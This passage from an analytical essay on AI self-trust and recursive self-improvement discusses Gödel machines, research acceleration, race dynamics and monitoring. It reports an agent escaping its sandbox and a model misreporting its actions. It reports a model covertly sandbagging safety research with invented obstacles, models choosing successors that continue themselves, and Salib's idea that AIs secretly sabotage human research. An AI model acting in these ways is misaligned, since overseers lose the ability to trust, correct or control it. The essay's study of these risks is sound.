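Christiano accepts the logic and asks how much time early research would save. An AI that reasons as well as people is as good as they are at assessing whether a system is reliable, so careful developers can give it the problem when they need the answer. Suppose the research would take ten people ten years. A thousand copies of an AI, each working as fast as one person, could do it in about five weeks if the work divides well. Saving five weeks might matter in a close race, but it is a small gain for a decade of work. If the solution depends on one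 difficult idea that has to come before everything else, the copies would save much less time and the early research would be worth more. Christiano calls his view an intuition and thinks the main disagreement is about whether the problem is unusually hard.

The same reasoning that reduces the benefit of early research also reduces the harm it could do. If a system with bad goals is putting off rewriting itself for lack of self-trust, and it can set a thousand copies of itself to work on the problem, a published solution brings its next rewrite forward by weeks instead of years.

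In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods. Theorems about self-trust partly fit this description, since AI systems now prove previously unproven theorems and software can check a formal proof. It is harder to check whether a theorem's assumptions describe a real system, and most of the doubts about the existing tiling results concern their assumptions.

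### One model among very many

In the 2013 discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Sinick gave a different reason to expect little from the research. He wanted MIRI to show that its model was not just one of, say, 10¹⁰ that were about equally likely to come true. His example was a chess program that adjusts how much it values each kind of position according to which values win more games. The program improves itself, but nobody would study it to learn how to keep an AI's goals stable.

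Sinick compared the development of AI to early bridge building. Engineers faced trillions of combinations of materials and designs, and they narrowed the choice by experiment. Finding that one material was too weak ruled out every design that used it. He expected AI to develop the same way, and thought safety research would become much more feasible once it was clearer what the first general AI would look like. He guessed that it would be a system of many interacting specialized parts, with no mathematically defined utility function.

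Yudkowsky answered that a first formal statement is useful because it lets people say exactly what is missing, which makes research unlike guessing one password out of 10¹⁰. His example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Once it existed, critics could state precise objections, such as that it might seize control of its own reward signal, or that its goals could refer only to what it observes and not to the world outside. Similarly, solving part of the problem for agents that use proofs made it possible to explain that the solution fails for agents that use probabilities because new evidence can overturn a probability but not a proof. Yudkowsky said that a list of five important properties the tiling design lacked would be significant progress.

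Later work partly supports him. Demski and colleagues kept the idea of tiling and the rule against predicting a successor's every action, but dropped the proofs. Their results were still sketches twelve years later, and they assume a utility function, which today's neural networks do not have written out anywhere. Yudkowsky's reply shows how a wrong model can lead to a better one, but not that the better one will arrive before the systems it is meant to describe.

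Another commenter thought it very likely that results like MIRI's are either necessary for any AI or useless for any AI. Publishing them is harmless if they are useless. If they are necessary, developers will have to find them anyway, but publishing them early could bring capable AI closer. The research could then speed up self-improvement even if no system was ever reluctant to rewrite itself.

### What the first system has to be like

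Christiano spends little time on the possibility that an AI will be careless about its successors. He says that an AI with well-calibrated beliefs and our values will, by construction, strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency. This is true, but it assumes calibration and shared values, which are the two things hardest to be sure of.

A system is *well calibrated* if what it considers 99 percent likely happens 99 percent of the time. Suppose the delivery system believes each rewrite has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining its goals, when the real figure is 5 percent. It will estimate the risk from ten rewrites at 1 percent instead of 40 percent. The system could be well calibrated about traffic, where it learns every day whether it was right, and still make this mistake about rewrites.

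Fallenstein worried most about this assumption. She could not see how to become confident that an AI would keep reasoning well in situations very different from any test, since nobody can run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many went well. In her account of their discussions, Yudkowsky at first thought that an AI able to prove fifty interesting theorems, to the satisfaction of top mathematicians, would probably reason well enough to keep its goals all the way to superintelligence. She replied that proving theorems does not test everything, such as what an AI will do when it learns that the world is not made of the things its goals refer to. She reports that this shifted his view significantly.

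Yudkowsky was more worried about the other assumption, that the first system has the right goals. Christiano agreed that this was the main difficulty but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help with it. By then the two sides were closer on self-trust than their starting positions suggest. Soares and Fallenstein likewise concede that an agent that reasoned perfectly would also reason well about its successors. They still want people to verify that reasoning because so much depends on it. They add that people cannot safely hand any research problem to a highly intelligent system that has a reason to deceive its makers.

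Yudkowsky expected AI to start improving itself in minor ways before it reached human level, much as programmers use compilers to avoid writing machine code. A system at that stage could not yet judge its successors as well as people can. Fallenstein thought that a small protected layer, which only people can change, would probably be enough for this period. She gave the example of Milawa, a program that checks proofs. Milawa replaces its checker with a more powerful one if given a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one would accept. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because the code that makes the replacement never changes, so the proof does not have to cover later replacements. But she considered such a design very problematic for an AI that acts in the world, because it would tie the AI to a single architecture.

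If the first system's goals are wrong, Christiano's argument still holds for the system but not for people. He gives A our values partly for convenience, and his five steps work equally well if *U* counts drivers' marks. A delivery system with that goal, if it reasoned well, could judge its successors by how many marks they would collect, and could research how to judge them better. The company could not safely delegate that work to it, and would have to rely on whatever people had worked out on their own.

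## Does a lack of self-trust slow down real AI systems?

Salib, Fallenstein and Christiano were all reasoning about systems that did not exist yet. Programs that rewrite their own code now exist, and AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. According to step 1 of the worry, a lack of self-trust keeps some systems from rewriting themselves. If that is true of today's systems, we should see examples of it, such as a program that rejects a rewrite because it cannot determine whether its goals would survive, or a company that delays a model for the same reason.

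### A machine that waits for proof

The *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first described in 2003, is a design for a program that can change any part of its own code, including the part that searches for changes. It makes a change only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. A delivery system built this way would keep its day-ahead planner until it had proved that the week-ahead planner gets more parcels to the right doors. The proof must be about the system's current goal, so a planner that pursued drivers' marks instead of correct deliveries should not pass.

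Such a machine would meet the Löbian obstacle once it considered a successor that also relied on proofs, but it would probably get stuck earlier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. They give the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and test software. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a new testing tool, may help the agent in one setup and confuse it in another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which reviews this line of work, notes that a practical version of Schmidhuber's machine was not feasible until powerful language models arrived.

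### A machine that runs tests instead

Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its test score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has, but they never reach zero.
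2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is poor.

The test scores therefore decide which agents are likely to have offspring, and a low score does not remove an agent. After 80 rounds, the best agent did much better than the first:

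| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (tasks from real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages), 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements were practical, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. They also worked when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent.

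In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In another, each agent had to build on the latest version because there was no archive to return to, and one bad change made the following ones harder. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a new version scored below its parent, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

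Zhang and colleagues did not need to solve self-trust, because their system never relies on any one version of itself. The agents cannot edit the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents, so an agent that stopped trying to solve programming tasks would score badly and have few offspring. This setup resembles the protected layer that Fallenstein described and works for the same reason. It also depends on being able to return to an earlier version, which the delivery system could not do if its new planner had taken control of the vans.

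The method protects only what the tests measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and found no harmful behavior. Even for programming, passing the tests is a weak guarantee of quality. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing SWE-bench solutions written by recent agents. If maintainers rejected the same share of the best Darwin Gödel agent's passing solutions, only about a quarter of its attempts would be usable.

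Later systems also rely on tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are likely to be. Two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Goal drift is a more realistic possibility in these two because they can change part of what the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed, but their designers still built them without a theory of self-trust.

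### Self-improvement with limited trust

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) gives a theoretical account of how self-improvement can proceed without a solution to reflective stability. It starts from John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can run an adequate model of itself.

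Their construction is a program that does the following:

1. It recovers its own source code, using a standard trick by which a program can print itself.
2. It simulates that code for at most *T* steps.
3. It scores what happened in the simulation.
4. It writes a modified version of itself, which can repeat the process.

The limit *T* avoids the obstacles that two theorems seem to pose to recursive self-improvement. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, and the Löbian obstacle prevents a consistent system from fully certifying its successor. But a program can always find out what happens within a fixed number of steps by running them, and the construction requires only approximate trust in the successor over the same period. The program may still miss the best possible change, and it approaches the best only as *T* grows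 without limit. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore conclude that the two theorems bound recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out.

This is convincing as a claim about whether self-improvement can continue, but much less reassuring about goals. If the delivery system simulates the week-ahead planner for 30 days, a planner that will start to chase drivers' marks on day 40 passes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reach a similar conclusion about safety. Because their program can eventually rewrite any part of itself, no safeguard inside it is sure to last, so they want people to control a boundary that the program cannot edit.

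They also offer a different explanation of what holds today's language models back. These models have only a partial picture of their own workings, and there is no evidence that they can inspect or deliberately change their own weights (the numbers that determine a network's behavior). Without outside feedback, the gains from trying to improve their own answers tend to level off after a few rounds. On this account, unaided self-improvement is limited mainly by ability, so solving self-trust alone would not remove the limit. The account is a conjecture about real models, though, because the theorems concern programs with an exact copy of their own code.

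### How much AI now contributes to AI research

People supply much of what the models lack, and together they are getting faster. In a November 2026 update to its *Research acceleration* report, OpenAI said that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the software that runs finished models.

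According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading models of the autumn. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas with an agent, and one credited the agent with important insights.

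Estimates of the overall effect vary with what they measure. The capabilities of leading models have grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to OpenAI's internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. That is about 17 percent higher than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year, which covers the period since late 2024.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found a larger change. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was quite uncertain about that estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).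 Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and people remained in control.

The most dramatic change is in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. The fall sped up sharply after GPT-5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that there was little difference between that model and GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which released the data, credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

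A narrower test asks agents to make one training algorithm faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six AI models start from an already highly tuned version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise.

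These results understate what AI can do now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. They still illustrate that people usually check improvements to AI research by measuring them. In the speedrun, it was enough for a change to make training reach the required quality faster, and nobody needed to know whether it preserved anyone's goals.

### What companies wait for

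People at the companies review much of what the agents produce. OpenAI found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Reviewing the work slows the research, but it is a check on quality. A new model also has to pass checks on its behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI also requires evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and says these requirements slow its releases.

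Safety concerns have delayed at least one model. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. In tests, the model had sometimes continued without asking permission and had misreported what it had done. The same month, an agent in training bypassed its isolation from the internet and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and some other work with its most powerful models while it added precautions.

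Companies do wait for assurance, and some of it concerns what a model is trying to do. They want to know whether the model behaves as people intend, while self-trust concerns whether a successor keeps the goals of the system that builds it. The two questions have the same answer only if the earlier system's goals were right. When a model exceeds its instructions, its makers want the next one to be different, and a proof that the next one had the same goals would mean the problem remained.

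A delay in release also need not delay research. Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models that its own staff were using. Companies also don't always stop when a model becomes better at improving AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI released it with closer monitoring and further alignment checks.

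### How much time there is to save

A simple formula limits how much a solution could speed things up. Suppose each cycle of improvement takes one unit of time, and a share *s* of it goes on establishing trust. If a solution made all that work unnecessary, the cycle would take 1 − *s*, so improvement would go at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A solution that removed only a quarter of the work would help much less:

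| Share of the cycle spent on trust (*s*) | Greatest speed-up if all of it goes | Greatest speed-up if a quarter of it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 1.03 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 1.05 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 1.25 times |

These are upper limits because people can establish trust while other work continues. If engineers check one planner while the system designs the next, removing the checks may save no time.

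The Darwin Gödel Machine spends a lot of time on tests, and one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks. But the tests measure programming ability, which it would need to measure anyway, so its *s* for goals is close to zero. By contrast, if Salib's cautious system waits five years for a way to align a successor that takes one year to build, its *s* is five sixths, and a solution could make the cycle six times as fast.

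Nobody seems to have published a figure for *s* at AI companies, but a few examples give an idea of its size. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the model activity it watches, though this varies a lot with the workload. Monitoring is then one sixth of the total (0.2/1.2), and dropping it would let the same computers do 1.2 times as much. The two-week pause in July would also be one sixth of a twelve-week cycle. If both slowdowns applied in full and a solution removed them, the cycle would be 1.44 times as fast.

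A theorem about self-trust would remove only a small part of these delays. Monitoring is meant to catch models that cheat or break out, and the pause followed a security failure. If a model had broken out, both measures would still be necessary for a successor that was certain to share its goals.

The documented hours that OpenAI's staff devote to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, but their share of all research time can't be worked out from that increase. If total research time had stayed the same, the share could have risen from 5 to 9 percent, or from 20 to 35 percent. The available evidence is thin, but it suggests that *s* is closer to 0.1 or 0.2 than to 0.8, at least at OpenAI in 2026.

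The share could grow quickly. Suppose trust takes one week of a ten-week cycle, so *s* is 0.1. If AI makes the other nine weeks of work ten times faster and checking still takes a week, the cycle takes 1.9 weeks. Trust then takes up 53 percent of the cycle, and the maximum speedup from a solution rises from 1.11 times to 2.1 times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same general concern, that tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of researchers' time and could hold back progress.

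In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that progress on alignment and monitoring will probably be too slow to allow the full acceleration. If companies then wait, the lack of assurance that their systems are aligned will limit their pace, and a method that provided that assurance would speed them up a great deal.

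They might also spend less time checking a model's goals, especially in a race. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses a similar bottleneck in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. One reply to Kwa points out that if half of a researcher's work is not coding, and every piece of code needs its full share of that other work, even instant coding could only double the output. An eightfold rise suggests that each piece of code needed less of the other work than before, or that much of the extra code was worth little. If developers cut back on checks in a similar way, a low *s* would mean that they were going ahead without assurance, and solving reflective stability would make them safer without making them much faster.

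The formula also counts only the time spent on trust, not the improvements that a system refuses outright. A delivery system that rejects the week-ahead planner in a second has an *s* near zero but loses all the benefit of the planner. Finding out whether this happens requires looking at what real systems do.

### Whether the plateau has arrived

Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, "if AIs have their way". But by every measure above, progress was faster in 2026 than before. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it was not confident.

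That does not refute Salib, because his condition was not met. People at OpenAI and Anthropic still decide which models to train. A model that would rather not have a successor can refuse to help or do poor work, but it cannot cancel the project. It is also unclear whether AI has reached the level he had in mind. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while other AI systems were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

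The same events do count against a stronger version of the reluctance argument, in which seeing the danger is enough to make a system hold back. GPT-4 could explain the danger. Much stronger models have since written most of Anthropic's code, including code for building their successors, with no proof of what goals those successors would have and no visible slowdown. Perhaps these models do not apply the argument to themselves, or their training to be helpful outweighs it. They may also expect a successor trained by the same company with similar methods to be much like them.

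### A model that did worse on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes held back on safety research, doing worse work without telling anyone. Researchers had noticed it adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One of them got nowhere for days using Astra for a study of sabotage by AI models, then made rapid progress with a different model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's findings.

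To test this, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Graders used a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

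OpenAI then removed various runs to see what accounted for the difference:

| Runs counted | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out runs where the model's reasoning showed an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out runs where the reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

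The gap nearly vanishes in the last row. Astra seems to have judged some of the tasks improper and done less work on them instead of refusing. This would fit with two other facts: an added instruction to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger, and safety researchers sometimes train models to evade monitoring or misbehave. However, removing runs after the fact cannot prove that the doubts caused the poor work, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives.

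Under the reluctance argument, a system that is protecting its goals should hold back when it works on more capable successors, because they threaten those goals. It should put full effort into alignment research, which might teach it to build a successor that shares its goals. Astra instead did better on the capabilities version and worse on the safety version.

The direction of the result would also fit another kind of self-protection, in which a misaligned model spoils safety research so that people can't detect or correct its goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, points out that such a model could help ensure that its successor was misaligned too. A model with that aim would have no reason to delay its successor. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning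 and grew from there, which suggests a more ordinary cause. In some tests, one automated grader used in that training favored quiet underperformance over both open refusal and full help, though OpenAI could not establish that this caused the gap.

The result is also weak evidence against the reluctance argument. It comes from one model, and the capabilities tasks did not necessarily threaten Astra's goals. The comparison would miss reluctance that affected both versions equally. Astra completed only 16 percent of the items even in the capabilities version, and the test cannot show whether it could have done more.

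A better experiment would ask a model to make the same technical improvement to an unrelated program and to its own successor. Only some runs would include good evidence that the successor would keep the model's goals. If the model did worse work on its successor, and the evidence removed the difference, a lack of self-trust would be a likely explanation. The experiment could adapt OpenAI's method of changing only names, comments and documentation, but the model would have to believe that the successor was real. That is becoming harder to arrange. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models can increasingly tell tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because the setting looks fake.

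## Which systems would gain most from a solution?

Even if an experiment showed that a model was holding back from work on its successor, people would still need to know which goals it was protecting. A delivery system might refuse a rewrite to keep getting parcels to the right doors, or to keep collecting drivers' marks. Step 3 of the worry is that a solution to reflective stability would help the system equally in both cases.

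In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would kill people after taking it, and he does not want that now. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill that made it value human welfare. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2013 that experience corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs about the world but not its values. Here he adds that experience does not correct its way of making decisions or its starting assumptions either, so its successors could inherit those indefinitely too.

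*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that errors can also make a system stable too early. Respecting both human cultures and individual freedom is difficult, and dropping one of them makes the task much easier. A system that makes this mistake while working out its values may keep it permanently.

### Four cases

How much a solution changes depends partly on whether the system cares about keeping its goals. A system "cares" here if it would turn down an otherwise attractive rewrite because the rewrite put its goals at risk. A system that doesn't care may fail to see the danger, or may see it and go ahead anyway. Combining this with good or bad goals gives four cases:

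| System | Without a solution | With a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Good goals, cares | Turns down rewrites it can't check, so it improves slowly | Improves faster and keeps its good goals |
| Good goals, doesn't care | Improves at full speed, and its goals may drift | No change, unless its makers insist on checking each rewrite; then it keeps its good goals |
| Bad goals, cares | Turns down rewrites it can't check, which gives people time to notice | Improves faster and keeps its bad goals |
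| Bad goals, doesn't care | Improves at full speed, and its goals may drift | No change, unless its makers insist on checking each rewrite; then it keeps its bad goals |

A solution would speed up only the systems that care about keeping their goals when they modify themselves. Suppose a delivery system wants parcels to reach the right doors and has been refusing to install a week-ahead planner because the planner might change that goal. With a solution, it could install the planner, which is the kind of result MIRI hoped for. A system that only wants drivers to mark parcels as delivered could install the planner too, and the company would have less time to discover that the system has the wrong goal. The paperclip AI in Gans's model also has bad goals, and its reluctance to improve itself protects people.

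A solution could still be useful to people when the system doesn't care whether its goals stay the same. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure your own goals stay the same. Engineers might therefore use the theory to check a rewrite proposed by such a system. But the check would compare the new version with the old one, so it would help only if the old version's goals were right.

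Drift is unlikely to help much even when a system's goals are bad to begin with, because there are far more wrong goals than right ones. A system that stopped optimizing for drivers' marks would be more likely to start optimizing for short routes or full vans than for deliveries.

### Whether today's models care

In the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (2025), KvmanThinking argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep that goal. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why anyone should be confident that a system able to improve itself would have one consistent set of goals. Charlie Steiner expected a long series of self-modifications to end in a system that protects its goals, but he thought it could start with something much less coherent, such as a language model or a person. faul_sname said that a language model told to speed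 up software for AI chips would reorder operations and write tests, but would be very unlikely to investigate whether the software would be used to train a rival.

If Steiner is right, a system could start out indifferent to changes in its goals and later begin to protect whatever goals it had drifted into by then. A solution would make little difference to how fast it improves itself before that point, but possibly a lot afterward.

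Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that a small amount of training can change whether a model cares. They made several versions of each of five openly available models and trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, and others learned that they were a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or recommendations for action.

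Hao and Ho then asked the models to imagine that they had built a more capable successor, which was about to replace them. A model could train the successor as its own continuation, have it obey the old model ahead of the operator, or have it follow the operator. The two most common choices were:

| What the model had learned that it was | Made the successor its continuation | Had the successor follow the operator |
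|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 85% |
| A running process | 10% | 86% |
| A family of models | 48% | 43% |
| A goal | 44% | 46% |
| A set of preferences | 43% | 41% |

The models that changed most were those whose "self" could continue in the successor. All the models were choosing in imaginary situations, without access to real tools or their own weights. The wording of the question also mattered. When Hao and Ho left out the option of following the operator and asked only what the successor should inherit, even the models without extra training passed on their own preferences 98 percent of the time.

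The results suggest that developers could unintentionally make a model care about its successor, and that most current models would leave the decision to people if offered the choice. A theorem that let those models trust their successors would change little unless the people in charge used it.

Models also differ in how willing they are to keep changing themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model could keep revising or declare that it had finished. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11 percent of its runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, and they persisted in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions.

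A model can make many changes to itself and keep its stated values without any theory of self-trust. But new instructions do not change the underlying network, or any values the models learned in training. Stroganov also measured only what the prompts said and did not test whether the models followed them.

### A race between two systems

Systems that don't care about their goals have an advantage over those that do. Caspar Oesterheld's 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk post on self-improvement races begins with arms races between countries. Under certain conditions, each country does best by putting nearly all its effort into making its AI more capable and almost none into safety, so an outcome that neither wants becomes almost certain. Oesterheld argues that rival AIs would face similar incentives. A system willing to take risks when it rewrites itself can improve faster, so its rivals have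 to take the same risks or lose.

Suppose two delivery systems are competing for a permanent contract to deliver all of a city's parcels. Winning is worth 1 to a system that still has its original goals, and any other outcome is worth 0. Each system can rewrite itself carefully or hastily:

- If both improve at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning.
- A hasty system always beats a careful one.
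- A careful system always keeps its goals, while a hasty one keeps them with a probability of 0.6.

The table shows what each choice is worth on average:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hasty | 0.6 | ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 |

Each system does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each gets 0.3, but would have got 0.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

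Now suppose that a solution to reflective stability makes careful rewriting as fast as hasty rewriting. A careful system then has an even chance against any rival:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hasty | ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 | ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 |

With the solution, both systems choose caution and their goals stop drifting. They improve at the same speed as before, because they were already racing as fast as they could.

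The numbers are only illustrative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which has a similar table for countries developing AI, warns against giving much weight to anything except the order of the payoffs. It also disputes that racing is in a country's interest, partly because racing makes the country's opponents more likely to race.

The order can easily change. If a hasty system beats a careful one only 75 percent of the time, haste is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 against a careful rival, which is less than the 0.5 from caution. Against a hasty rival, haste is still better, at 0.3 compared with 0.25 for caution. Each system now does best by copying the other, so two careful systems could both stay careful. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Salib suggests that AI development among people may be a stag hunt, and thinks that stag hunts may be somewhat easier to resolve. At an AI safety event that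 Conitzer attended in October 2026, some participants likewise said that the choice to begin recursive self-improvement is not a prisoner's dilemma.

With the probability of keeping the goals fixed at 0.6, the result depends on how reliably haste wins:

| How often a hasty system beats a careful one | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 70% | Caution, whatever the rival does |
| 70% to 83% | Whatever the rival chooses |
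| More than 83% | Haste, whatever the rival does |

This makes the effect of a solution less predictable. If two systems had both settled on caution, a solution would let them improve themselves at full speed, which is the outcome that causes worry. If they were already racing, it would mainly preserve their goals. To do that, it would not have to make careful rewriting as fast as hasty rewriting, because caution would be the better choice once careful systems won more than 30 percent of their races against hasty ones.

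The systems' attitudes to each other also matter. Oesterheld notes that most people's values are fairly similar compared with those of a random AI, so a country might prefer its enemy's victory to an AI that nobody controls. An AI whose rival has completely alien goals has less to lose by gambling. In the original example, suppose that each system valued its rival's victory at 0.5 instead of 0, provided the rival kept its own goals. Two careful systems would then expect 0.75 each, and a system that switched to haste would expect only 0.6. Oesterheld adds that AIs might be better than people at negotiating compromises.

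*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how 338 people, playing in pairs, behaved in such a race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a bigger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people took risks. They took more risks after their opponent did, and tended to take more when they were behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models playing the same kind of race adopt more extreme policies than people do.

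Some systems would not see the danger, so they would always be hasty and never weigh up the choice. Against such a rival, a careful system in the original example can expect 0 without a solution and 0.5 with one. Careful systems competing with careless ones therefore stand to gain the most. A solution could save a careful system with good goals that would otherwise lose, but it would do the same for a careful system that wanted drivers' marks.

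### Whether AIs could agree to hold back

Salib considers the possibility that a race would force AIs to improve themselves even if none of them wanted to. He argues that they could resist together. They might show each other their code, so that each could see what the others planned to do. An AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could work out the copy's plans from its own. There might also be only a few AIs able to improve themselves, and small groups find it easier to cooperate. (Salib acknowledges that reading another AI's code may be a hard problem in itself.)

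People might still build a more capable AI, so he suggests that the AIs could also hinder human research by corrupting data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results. He presents this as a way that AIs might stop people from destroying themselves, but most people would consider it a serious failure of control for AIs to secretly sabotage the people responsible for them.

An agreement of this kind fails if even one member breaks it. In the discussion that KvmanThinking started, faul_sname imagined 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a successor that might not share their goals. The remaining agent builds it, either because it doesn't care or because it wrongly believes that its goals are safe. Even if each agent had a 99 percent chance of refusing, and the chances were independent, all 100 would refuse only about 37 percent of the time. With five agents, the figure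 would be 95 percent. This is why the possibility that there may be few agents matters so much to Salib's argument.

Josh Snider raised a different objection in the same discussion, arguing that if AIs become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. Evidence from AI companies supports him, since people still decide which models to train. Salib himself warns that people might improve AI using narrow AI systems that are unaware of their own goals. He considers this a serious danger but does not count it as self-improvement.

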